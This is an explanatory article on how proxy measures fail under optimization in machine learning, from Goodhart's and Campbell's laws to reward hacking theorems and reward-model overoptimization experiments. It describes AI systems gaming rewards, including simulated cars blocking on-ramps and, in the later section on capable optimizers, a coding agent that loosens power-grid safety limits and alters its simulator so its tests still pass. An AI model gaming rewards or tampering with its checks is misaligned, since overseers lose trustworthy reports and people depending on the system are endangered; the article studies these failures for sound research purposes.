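# When a cheap signal stands in for an expensive quantity: how proxies mislead in machine learning and how to check them

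## What is a proxy, and what does it mean for one to be faithful?

A proxy is a quantity that people measure or optimize in place of another quantity, the target, which is what matters for their decision. Targets are usually slow or expensive to measure, and some can't be measured at all. For example, a drug company that wants to know whether its drug lengthens lives might measure blood pressure instead. A company that wants to know whether its language model gives good advice might count how often users click a thumbs-up button. Machine learning, the building of programs that learn their behaviour from data, relies heavily on proxies because training means repeatedly adjusting a model to improve some number, which has to be available at every step.

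Fidelity is how well a proxy tracks its target for a stated use. The definition includes the use because the same proxy can be reliable for deciding which of two models is better but useless for deciding whether either is good enough.

### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

The best-known warning about proxies came from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began targeting the money supply, which looked easier to manage. Economists measure money in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure whose relation to national income, and so to inflation, had been most stable. By 1975 many of those relations had broken down. An oil shock and a property boom and bust would have weakened some of them anyway, but the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that the measures the banks had targeted seemed to have failed worst.

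Goodhart stated this as a law at a conference in Sydney that year: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." (*Problems of monetary management*, 1975). Goodhart later called it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on some limited observation but no deeper analysis, in the reference entry *Goodhart's law* (2018).

The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), on audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern was restating a line of Keith Hoskin's from the year before. She uses "target" in its everyday sense of a number to hit, so in the vocabulary of proxies and targets, her sentence is about a proxy that people have started to aim at.

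Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, had a similar law, and probably had it first, since he presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) at a conference in Hungary in May 1974. Campbell argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more it is subject to "corruption pressures" and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was meant to track. He gave the example of police departments that officials judged by the share of crimes they solved. Some officers delayed recording complaints until they had solved them, which made the figure unreliable. Burglars could also get lighter sentences by confessing to extra burglaries, some of which they had probably not committed, so the indicator distorted the justice process as well. Campbell took such evidence seriously but admitted that it was mostly anecdotal.

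David Manheim's *Building less-flawed metrics* distinguishes Campbell's law from Goodhart's law, though writers often treat them as one. Campbell saw participants exploiting a metric, whereas Goodhart saw an inference about a system fail when the rules changed, which can happen even if nobody cheats.

Taken literally, Goodhart's sentence is too strong. The blog Unintended Consequences, in *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)*, quotes a counterexample from Noah Smith. Populations that washed their hands more had less communicable disease. Governments then applied pressure for control purposes, by making food workers wash their hands and having schools teach it, and the correlation still holds. So it is safer to read the law as an observation that a measure often becomes less reliable once people use it as a goal. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s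 Law*, define a Goodhart effect more narrowly, as a case in which optimization causes the statistical relation between goal and proxy to collapse. Hand-washing shows no Goodhart effect under that definition, which leaves the question of why some relations survive pressure and others do not.

Goodhart later applied his law to machine learning. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) consider uses such as credit scoring, where people have a reason to manipulate the algorithm's inputs. They found that statisticians who ignore the cost of that manipulation tune their models in a way that is worse for society.

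### Where the proxies are in machine learning

A language model passes through several stages on its way to the public, and at each one a cheap signal replaces an expensive one.

In pretraining, the developer trains the model on a large body of text to predict each next word or piece of a word. The signal is the loss, a number that is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. Most developers use the loss as a stand-in for general capability, which is hard to measure, because the loss tends to fall as models become more capable.

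Developers also use small training runs as a proxy for large ones before pretraining starts, when they choose the text. Training a full-size model on every candidate collection would cost far too much. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes the standard approach as training small models on each collection and ranking the collections by how well those models do.

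The developer then trains the model by reward, adjusting it to produce outputs that score well. Ideally a person would judge each output, but training needs far more judgments than people can supply. Developers therefore collect a limited number of preferences from people or other models and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which output the judge would prefer and scores the rest automatically. For programming tasks, the score may instead come from automated tests, with passing the tests used as a proxy for being correct. A reward model's score is a proxy for a person's approval, which is itself a proxy for the quality of the answer, and the person may not be able to judge that quality.

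Developers evaluate a model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and use the score as a proxy for how much useful work the model could do. When no simple rule can grade an answer, as with an essay, another model often grades it instead of a person.

When deciding whether to release a model, a developer wants to know how it will behave with users over the coming months, but only has evidence of how it behaved in tests. After release, the developer has plenty of clicks, ratings and return visits to use as proxies for whether users are better off. If the developer then trains the next version on those ratings, what began as a measurement becomes an objective.

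### Three uses

Ratings put to a new use in this way need to be checked again, because a proxy must meet different requirements depending on whether it is used to estimate a level, rank options or serve as an optimization target.

To decide whether a model answers medical questions correctly often enough to release, we have to estimate a level, so the proxy scores must be close to the true values. If we only want to know which of two datasets makes the better model, we are ranking, and the proxy only has to put them in the right order, even if the size of its scores is meaningless.

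Researchers in offline reinforcement learning have had to be careful about this difference. They train systems to act using recorded data alone, because trial and error would be too expensive or dangerous, in hospitals for instance. They compare candidate policies (rules for choosing actions) by estimating from the records how well each would do. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which deals with healthcare, leaves out the usual squared-error measure because the estimates "only need to correlate well" with true performance to select a good policy. But if all the candidates are bad, the best one is bad too. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that whoever deploys the chosen policy may still need an absolute measure of its quality, to judge the cost and danger of doing so.

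Optimization is the most demanding use of a proxy. Ranking compares options that already exist, but a training process produces new ones and keeps whatever scores well. The proxy therefore has to remain faithful for outputs that nobody had seen when they checked it.

### Measuring fidelity

Suppose someone has measured the true scores of five models and wants to use them to judge two proxies, P and Q.

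| Model | Target | Proxy P | Proxy Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 51 | 60 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| C | 70 | 71 | 80 |
| D | 80 | 83 | 90 |
| E | 82 | 81 | 92 |

*Correlation* (Pearson's) measures how closely the points in a plot of proxy against target follow a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, and for P it is 0.99.

*Rank correlation* (Spearman's) is the same calculation with each score replaced by its rank. When there are no ties, it equals $1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$, where $n$ is the number of options and $d_i$ is the difference between option $i$'s two ranks. P swaps D and E, so each is one place off, and the rank correlation is $1 - 12/120 = 0.9$.

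*Decision accuracy* is the share of pairs that the proxy puts in the same order as the target. Five models make ten pairs, and P orders nine of them correctly. Coin-flipping would get about half right. The measure is common in work on pretraining data. In *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson and colleagues trained models of 14 sizes on 25 collections of text and counted how many of the 300 pairs of collections the small models ranked correctly.

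*Bias* is the average of proxy minus target. P's errors are +1, 0, +1, +3 and −1, so its bias is 0.8 points. Positive and negative errors cancel in this average, so anyone interested in levels should also check the mean absolute error, which ignores the signs and is 1.2 points for P.

*Regret* is the target value lost by following the proxy:

$$\text{regret} = \max_i t_i - t_k, \qquad k = \arg\max_i p_i$$

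Here $t_i$ and $p_i$ are the target and proxy scores of option $i$, and $k$ is the option with the highest proxy score. Someone using P would choose D, which has a target score of 80. E has a target score of 82, so the regret is 2 points.

So a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 picks the wrong winner. Whether that matters depends on the gap between the top two true scores, which rank correlation and decision accuracy ignore. If E's true score were 95 and nothing else changed, rank correlation would still be 0.9 and decision accuracy still nine in ten, but the regret would be 15. Ordinary correlation would fall only to 0.93. If P had instead swapped A and B rather than D and E, rank correlation and decision accuracy would again be the same, but the regret would be zero. Regret is the more useful measure for someone who wants one good model, while decision accuracy suits someone who faces many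 separate two-way choices.

You can reduce the regret with little extra measurement by using the proxy to choose a shortlist and then measuring the target for each option on it. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines regret@k for this purpose as the gap in target value between the best option overall and the best among the $k$ options with the highest proxy scores. P's regret@1 is 2 points and its regret@2 is zero, because a shortlist of two includes both D and E.

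Q scores every model 10 points too high. It still ranks them perfectly, with perfect correlation, rank correlation and decision accuracy and zero regret, but the offset causes mistakes when a decision depends on the score itself. Suppose the rule is to release any model whose true score is 75 or more. Q gives model C an 80, so C would be released even though its true score is 70. P is worse at ranking but gets all five release decisions right. A perfect ranking therefore doesn't show that a proxy's absolute error is small, although a proxy with no absolute error must rank perfectly.

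Once someone knows about Q's error, they can correct it by subtracting 10. This is the simplest case of calibration, a fitted mapping from proxy scores to expected target values. Fitting the mapping requires at least a few measurements of the target, and the correction helps in other settings only if the offset is the same.

All of these numbers depend on the chosen target. In the *DataDecide* comparisons, the target is the average accuracy of one-billion-parameter models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. This is a sensible target, but it is itself a proxy for usefulness, so a small run could predict it perfectly without showing whether the large model is useful.

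These measures also don't show whether P stays accurate when someone optimizes for it. Suppose a search for higher values of P finds a sixth model, F, which scores 95 on P but has a true score of 40. Anyone choosing by P now picks F, with a regret of 42 points, and the correlation across all six models falls to 0.09. The earlier correlation of 0.99 was correct, but only for the first five models.

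### Poor from the start, or made poor

A proxy that leads to a bad decision was often a poor measure to begin with, though people are quick to cite Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy to get worse once people optimize for it. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* gives two reasons why a proxy can be poor from the start, limited time and limited resources. A journal cannot know whether a study will replicate before accepting it, and an exam has room for only so many questions. Even when nobody games it, the benchmark accuracy of very small language models is noisy or no better than guessing, according to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*.

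Other proxies work until someone uses them to select among options. To tell which kind of failure has occurred, one can measure fidelity on options that nobody chose for their proxy scores and again on options that somebody did. If the proxy does badly on both, it was a poor measure and a better one is needed. If it does well on the unselected options and badly on the selected ones, selection caused the failure, though the comparison doesn't show which of several mechanisms was responsible, and the original validation study may have been sound. The two kinds of failure can also combine, since an optimizer can exploit an error that is harmless in an ordinary sample.

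Campbell thought that school achievement tests may well be good indicators under normal teaching, but become bad ones when raising the score becomes the goal of teaching. His example was an experiment in Texarkana, where private contractors gave extra lessons to children who had fallen behind and were paid according to each pupil's gain on a test. The contractors taught the answers to specific questions on the final test. They argued that the agreed goal was a higher score on that one test, and it took an outside evaluator to uncover what they were doing.

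## Why does choosing by a proxy make it less reliable?

The Texarkana contractors spoiled a test by teaching its answers, but a proxy can also fail when nobody cheats and its errors are random. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed that selection can make a proxy fail in at least four ways. Manheim and Garrabrant later described each with a simple model, and they call the four regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

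### Four mechanisms

The regressional effect comes from chance error and occurs with any inexact measure. An option can get a high proxy score by being good or by being lucky, and the top scorers are usually a bit of both. Suppose a developer trains fifty versions of a model and releases the one with the best score on a 200-question test. That version is probably better than average, but it probably also got lucky with the questions, so it will tend to score lower on new ones.

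In the extremal case, strong selection picks options unlike any on which people checked the proxy. Someone might fit a simple curve to data from a narrow range, where the terms they left out are small, and then search for the input with the highest predicted value. The search ends up far outside that range, where the missing terms matter. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with many human drivers. The designer wants short commutes but rewards average speed, which is correlated with short commutes when people drive normally. Self-driving cars trained to maximize average speed learned to block the highway's on-ramps. Traffic on the highway then moved freely, which raised the average even though the cars on the ramps were stopped.

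In the causal mechanism, someone raises the proxy without improving the target. Laidlaw and colleagues also use a toy world in which a robot should water tomatoes. The robot earns extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appear to be watered, so it can score well and leave them dry. A proxy that rewards a step on the way to the goal can cause similar trouble. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that earns a large reward $M$ for reaching a final state, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy gives even $M/20$ for each moment in an intermediate state, the agent gets the highest average proxy reward by staying there and never reaching the final state.

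Adversarial failures involve another party with its own aims. Suppose a developer uses a quality classifier to choose web pages for training, and an advertiser finds out which pages the classifier overrates. The advertiser can put its slogans on those pages. The slogans may still be rare on the web, but they will be common in the training data because the classifier favours the pages that carry them. Manheim and Garrabrant also include cases in which the incentive itself creates the conflict. They call these cobra effects, after a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. The Texarkana contractors fit this pattern, since their pay depended on the test.

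Several mechanisms can operate at once, and they need different remedies. A longer test reduces chance error, but it wouldn't have unblocked the on-ramps.

### When the errors are pure chance

The regressional effect is easy to calculate. Let $V$ be an option's true value, $X$ the error, and $U = V + X$ the proxy score. Assume $V$ and $X$ are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

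If we know only that an option scored $u$, we have no reason to attribute more of the score to $V$ than to $X$, because the two have the same distribution. Their expected values must therefore be equal, and since they add up to $u$, each is half of it:

$$E[V \mid U = u] = \frac{u}{2}$$

More generally, if $V$ and $X$ have variances $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_X^2$, the expected true value is $u\,\sigma_V^2/(\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2)$. The less noisy the proxy, the closer this is to $u$.

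Now suppose we keep the one of 100 options with the highest proxy score. When the options are a model's outputs, machine learning researchers call this best-of-n, here with n = 100. The highest of 100 standard normal values is about 2.51 on average. Proxy scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the highest averages $2.51 \times 1.414 \approx 3.55$. The winner's expected true value is half of that, about 1.77. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of options.

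| Options | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true value | Best true value available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

As the search widens, the gap between the winner's proxy score and its true value grows from about 1.1 to 2.7, but the true value still rises at every step. Anyone who takes the proxy score at face value will expect too much, but searching less would have given them a worse winner. Halving every score removes the overestimate without changing the ranking. Chance error of this kind therefore explains why winners fall short of their proxy scores, but not why more optimization sometimes lowers the true value.

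### When the errors are heavy-tailed

The calculation changes if the errors are heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows, so extreme values are rare but more common than under a bell curve. Stock market returns are a familiar example.

We can see the difference by keeping everything else the same but drawing the error from a heavy-tailed distribution that also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 (a rescaled Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom).

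| Proxy score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 0.20 |

At a proxy score of 3, an option's average true value is almost the same whether the error is normal or heavy-tailed. At a score of 10, the average is 5 with normal error and 0.42 with heavy-tailed error. When the error is normal, a score of 10 most likely combines a fairly large true value with a fairly large error, because either one reaching 10 alone would be extremely rare. When the error is heavy-tailed, one huge error is much more likely than a true value of 5, so the chosen option's score comes almost entirely from error.

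As the search gets larger, the winner's expected true value therefore falls towards zero, the average of all the options. Beyond some point, more searching makes the choice worse, although never worse than picking at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal and strong when it is harmful. They proved that the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure determines whether the weak or strong form occurs.

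### What heavy tails do to KL penalties

Developers who train a language model on a reward model's scores usually try to keep it close to its starting point, where they expect the scores to be accurate. They do this with a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's distribution of outputs, $P$, has moved from the original distribution, $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

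Training then maximizes the average proxy reward minus $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. For best-of-n it is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 3.6 nats for the best of 100. It grows slowly with $n$. OpenAI points out that best-of-n would need about 60,000 outputs to reach 10 nats, the divergence at which the true objective typically began to fall in its reinforcement learning work.

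*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy reward has a heavy tail. Some models then achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model, but have no more true value than the original.

Suppose the original model has a chance of $1/x^3$ of producing an output with a proxy reward above $x$, so a reward above 10,000 comes up once in a trillion outputs. Suppose we then change the model so that it produces one of these outputs once in a thousand times and otherwise behaves as before. The average proxy reward rises by at least $10{,}000/1{,}000 = 10$ points, but the KL divergence is only about $0.001 \times \log(10^9) \approx 0.02$ nats. With a threshold of a million and a frequency of one in 100,000, the average proxy reward rises just as much and the KL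 divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. The average true value hardly changes in either case, because the model almost always does what it did before. If the chance of exceeding $x$ were $e^{-x}$ instead, which is not a heavy tail, the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 10 nats at either threshold.

The proof shows that such models exist but doesn't show that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would grow together, which might let true value grow too. They are less hopeful when a developer caps the divergence at a fixed level, because once the reward is large, a model can raise it more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers.

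They also show, more reassuringly, that if the true value has no upper limit and the error is light-tailed and independent of it, relaxing the penalty raises the expected true value without limit. To see which case applies in practice, they scored 30,000 random strings of text with each of two open reward models, and used one of the models to score 16,000 passages written by a language model. The scores for the written passages looked roughly normal, but some of the results for random strings were ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring text found nothing like the exploit in the proof. Using the best text it found 1% of the time would have required over 13 nats of KL divergence for a gain of less than 0.03 points. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and they tested only two models.

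### Errors that depend on the true value

Light tails alone don't make a proxy safe. Other researchers have seen true quality fall as they optimize against reward models, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this happens because the errors aren't independent of the true value.

In their example, the proxy is unbiased at every level of true value. Options with a true value between −1 and 1 have noisy scores, and all the others have perfectly accurate ones. A score of 5 could come from an option worth 5 or from a mediocre one with a large error, but the mediocre one is thousands of times more likely because there are so many of them. The winner's expected true value stays at or below about 1, no matter how strong the selection is.

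The errors don't have to be random. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats a reward as a weighted mixture of true acceptability and a spurious component, and gives a case with two possible answers in which training lowers the true acceptance rate. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that people would accept answer A 90% of the time and answer B 60% of the time, and the model starts out giving each equally often. The reward is 0.7 times the acceptance rate, plus 0.3 for B because it has a confident tone, so A scores 0.63 and B scores 0.72. Training moves the model towards B, and the acceptance rate falls from 75% towards 60%. All the numbers are between 0 and 1, so the fall isn't caused by a heavy tail.

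In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They dropped the assumption that the goal and the discrepancy are independent, and found that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both have light tails. They also found an example with a heavy-tailed discrepancy in which overoptimization occurs. If "the effect" means what happens to the expected true value, their light-tailed finding can't cover every form of dependence, because the example with noisy mediocre options has light tails and its gain is still bounded.

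### What the available options allow

So far the options have been random draws with no structure connecting them. Other theorems start from the options themselves and describe what an optimizer can do with them.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe to optimize regardless of the method used. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if one policy can have a higher proxy reward than another but a lower true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

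They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, because a higher proxy score never comes with fewer clean rooms. If it counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one.

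Even the harmless proxy can mislead when the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and does so 60% of the time, has a proxy reward of 0.6 and a true reward of 0.6. One that cleans the attic 50% of the time and always cleans the kitchen has a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 1.5, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher. When the robot may choose any probabilities, its policies can vary continuously in every direction. Skalse and colleagues proved that a proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, apart from trivial cases in which one of the rewards gives every policy the same score. The result still holds among policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy.

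A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so each reward function defines one direction of improvement in the space of these frequencies. Unless two rewards point in the same direction, some small step raises one and lowers the other. With a finite list of policies, the policy that step leads to may not be on the list, and Skalse and colleagues proved that any true reward then has some unhackable proxy that doesn't rank the policies identically. They also stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked.

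*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines how a proxy that leaves something out can make harm inevitable. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, the proxy covers only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. In the paper's example, the designers of a recommender system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but reward the system only for revenue and quality. Utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100.

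Suppose the system starts with revenue and quality at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total utility of 16. Shifting resources towards revenue and quality raises utility at first, to a peak of 20 when all four attributes equal 5. But the proxy keeps rising until revenue and quality reach about 7.1 and the other two reach zero. Utility is then 14.1, less than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that an optimizer with a fixed, incomplete proxy will eventually push utility below any given level if two conditions hold. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, which diminishing returns can ensure. Second, at least one attribute the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough. They describe two ways to avoid this outcome. The optimizer could hold the omitted attributes constant, though this is hard when nobody has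 listed them. Or people could keep updating the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the moment, provided the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for them to keep up.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the possible policies as a region with flat sides, in which an optimizer moves in whichever direction raises the proxy fastest. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises at first. When the optimizer reaches a side of the region, it has to move along that side, and the new direction may lower the true reward while still raising the proxy.

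For example, suppose each policy is a point $(x, y)$ in the triangle defined by $x \ge 0$, $y \ge 0$ and $y + x/2 \le 1$. The true reward is $y$ and the proxy is $x + y$, so the directions in which they increase fastest are 45 degrees apart. Starting from $(0, 0)$, an optimizer that follows the proxy moves diagonally until it reaches the sloping side at $(2/3, 2/3)$, then moves down that side to $(2, 0)$. The proxy rises throughout, from 0 to 4/3 to 2, while the true reward rises from 0 to 2/3 and then falls back to 0.

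In experiments on small simulated worlds, such as grids and randomly generated problems, Karwowski and colleagues found that the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. They also derived a rule for stopping before the true reward starts to fall, which requires an upper bound $\theta$ on the angle between the true and proxy rewards. Training stops when the proxy gained per unit of movement falls below $\sin\theta$ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. In the triangle, that threshold is 1. The gain is about 1.41 on the diagonal and 0.45 on the sloping side, so the rule stops the optimizer at the turn.

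The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It has to stop as soon as any true reward within the angle could begin to fall, even if most would go on rising. If the bound on the angle is too small, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Staying near familiar behaviour

A bound on the angle is hard to obtain because it concerns all possible policies. People usually choose a proxy because it works on behaviour they have seen. Laidlaw and colleagues build this into their definition, which requires a proxy to correlate with the true reward on the situations and actions that arise under a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. They define reward hacking as optimizing the proxy and getting less true reward than the base policy does.

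They proved a lower bound on the change in true reward. Let $r$ be the correlation under the base policy, let $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ be the changes from the base policy, each in standard deviations, and let $\chi^2$ measure how far the new policy has moved. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of one standard deviation and a $\chi^2$ of 1, the true reward must rise by at least half a standard deviation. If $\chi^2$ is 4 instead, the bound is −0.25 standard deviations, so the true reward might fall. The formula applies only if the base policy has some chance of doing anything the new policy does. It also doesn't guarantee that any policy has a positive bound.

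The choice of $\chi^2$ matters because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the ratio between an output's frequency under the new policy and its frequency under the old one, whereas $\chi^2$ depends on the ratio itself. The exploit that raised an output's frequency from one in a trillion to one in a thousand added only 0.02 nats of KL divergence, but its $\chi^2$ is about a million, so a penalty on $\chi^2$ would rule it out.

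The penalty's effect also depends on whether it compares actions or the situations they lead to. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than usual at each step can take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range, even though each action looks normal. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore prefer to penalize differences in the situations a policy reaches. For a chatbot that answers one message at a time, the two comparisons are equivalent.

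Unpenalized training on the proxy led to reward hacking in all five environments tested. In the traffic simulator, it lowered the true reward, which is the negative of total commuting time, from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380. Training with the best $\chi^2$ penalty instead raised it to −1,150, close to the −930 from training directly on the true reward.

### When the optimizer is very capable

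*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers the opposite situation, in which the optimizer has an accurate model of its environment and is free to pursue whatever scores highest on the proxy. The proxy is fixed in advance and scores only outcomes, not the actions that produced them.

They compare two baselines. A machine that acts at random is useless but mostly harmless, because it takes skill to do serious damage. A highly capable machine with an arbitrary goal would probably do far worse, since it would rearrange the world to suit that goal. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold between the two. For a given threshold, they then derive how much information about people's true preferences the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

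$$\text{bits needed} \ge \frac{1}{p}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{threshold}\,\big\|\,\text{arbitrary goal}\big)$$

The divergence compares two weighted coins, one for the safety threshold and one for roughly the value that an arbitrary goal achieves. It grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The quantity $p$ is the highest chance a capable agent could have of bringing about any single outcome if it tried. When $p$ is small, any one good outcome the designer describes will probably be unattainable, so the designer must supply a long list of alternatives.

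How worrying this bound is depends on the numbers. If the threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary goal achieves 0.01 and $p$ is one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, a small file of under 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitively large figure because they estimate that describing one outcome for a coding agent, including all its future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that the list would need millions or billions of outcomes.

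They illustrate the danger with a coding agent that runs the software for a power grid. The agent is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. A designer who foresaw this could forbid it, but would also have to foresee every other way to game the reward.

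The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this by letting outcomes fall into known groups of equal value, but the groups remain independent. They also prove that with any amount of information, however small, some proxy and some limited amount of optimization do better than acting at random, provided that some of the best random policies are really better than others. They call this "Goldilocks' Law".

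### Is harm inevitable?

Kwa and colleagues proved that optimizing a proxy harder can raise true value without limit, while Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that it can lower utility without limit. Both results can hold because Kwa and colleagues assume that the proxy's error is independent of the true value and that there are always better options to find. In the recommender example, resources are fixed, so beyond a certain point every gain in revenue reduces diversity and well-being. The proxy's error is then tied to what the designers lose, and having light-tailed error doesn't prevent the loss.

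Skalse and colleagues found that almost every proxy is hackable, yet Karwowski and colleagues saw the true reward drop in only about a fifth of their experiments. A proxy is hackable if it ranks a single pair of policies in the wrong order, even if no training run would move from one to the other, whereas the true reward drops only if the optimizer actually moves toward worse policies. Whether a proxy is hackable also depends on the set of options. An imperfect proxy may never rank a worse model above a better one when someone is choosing among five finished models, but it almost certainly will when someone is training a model by small adjustments.

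The guarantee of Laidlaw and colleagues and the warning of Marklund and colleagues also differ in the options they consider. The guarantee covers policies that stay near behaviour on which the proxy is known to work, while the warning assumes that an agent can reach any outcome and that the value of ordinary outcomes is no guide to the value of unfamiliar ones. Neither assumption fits current systems well, because developers limit how far training moves a model and similar outcomes usually have similar value. But a more capable agent can reach more outcomes unlike any its designers have checked, so the warning becomes more relevant as capabilities grow.

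Some of these assumptions are easier to check than others for a particular reward model. Kwa and colleagues could study the tails using proxy scores alone, but checking whether the errors depend on true value requires measuring the true value of the outputs that score highest.

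## How far can a learned reward be optimized before the true quantity falls?

To measure how optimization affects the true quality of a language model's answers, researchers would have to pay people to judge new answers at every stage of training. In 2022, three researchers at OpenAI avoided that cost by using a large reward model in place of the people and treating its score for any answer as the true one. Many later studies of overoptimization, the stage at which raising the proxy further lowers the target, use their design or a variant of it.

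### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is usually a language model altered to output a single number instead of the next word. It learns from comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two answers and a record of which answer a judge preferred. Most developers link scores to choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference between their scores:

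$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of $\log(1+e^{r_{\text{rejected}}-r_{\text{chosen}}})$ over all the comparisons. Since only differences count, adding 10 to every score would change nothing. Raw scores can therefore show which of two answers is likely to be preferred, but not whether either is good enough.

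Developers optimize for the score in two main ways. Best-of-n leaves the language model unchanged, and the KL divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary answers is only about $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts the language model, called the policy, to make its high-scoring answers more likely, and the policy can move much further from where it started.

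### The gold-reward experiment

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as the true reward, called the gold reward. A language model wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, and the researchers marked the answer with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept another 10,000 for testing. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked its proxy and gold scores.

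The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, they fitted one curve to the gold score for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The original model scores zero, and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold score. A larger $\alpha$ means a faster initial gain, and a larger $\beta$ means an earlier and steeper decline. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. They found the reinforcement learning formula by trying several. It can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

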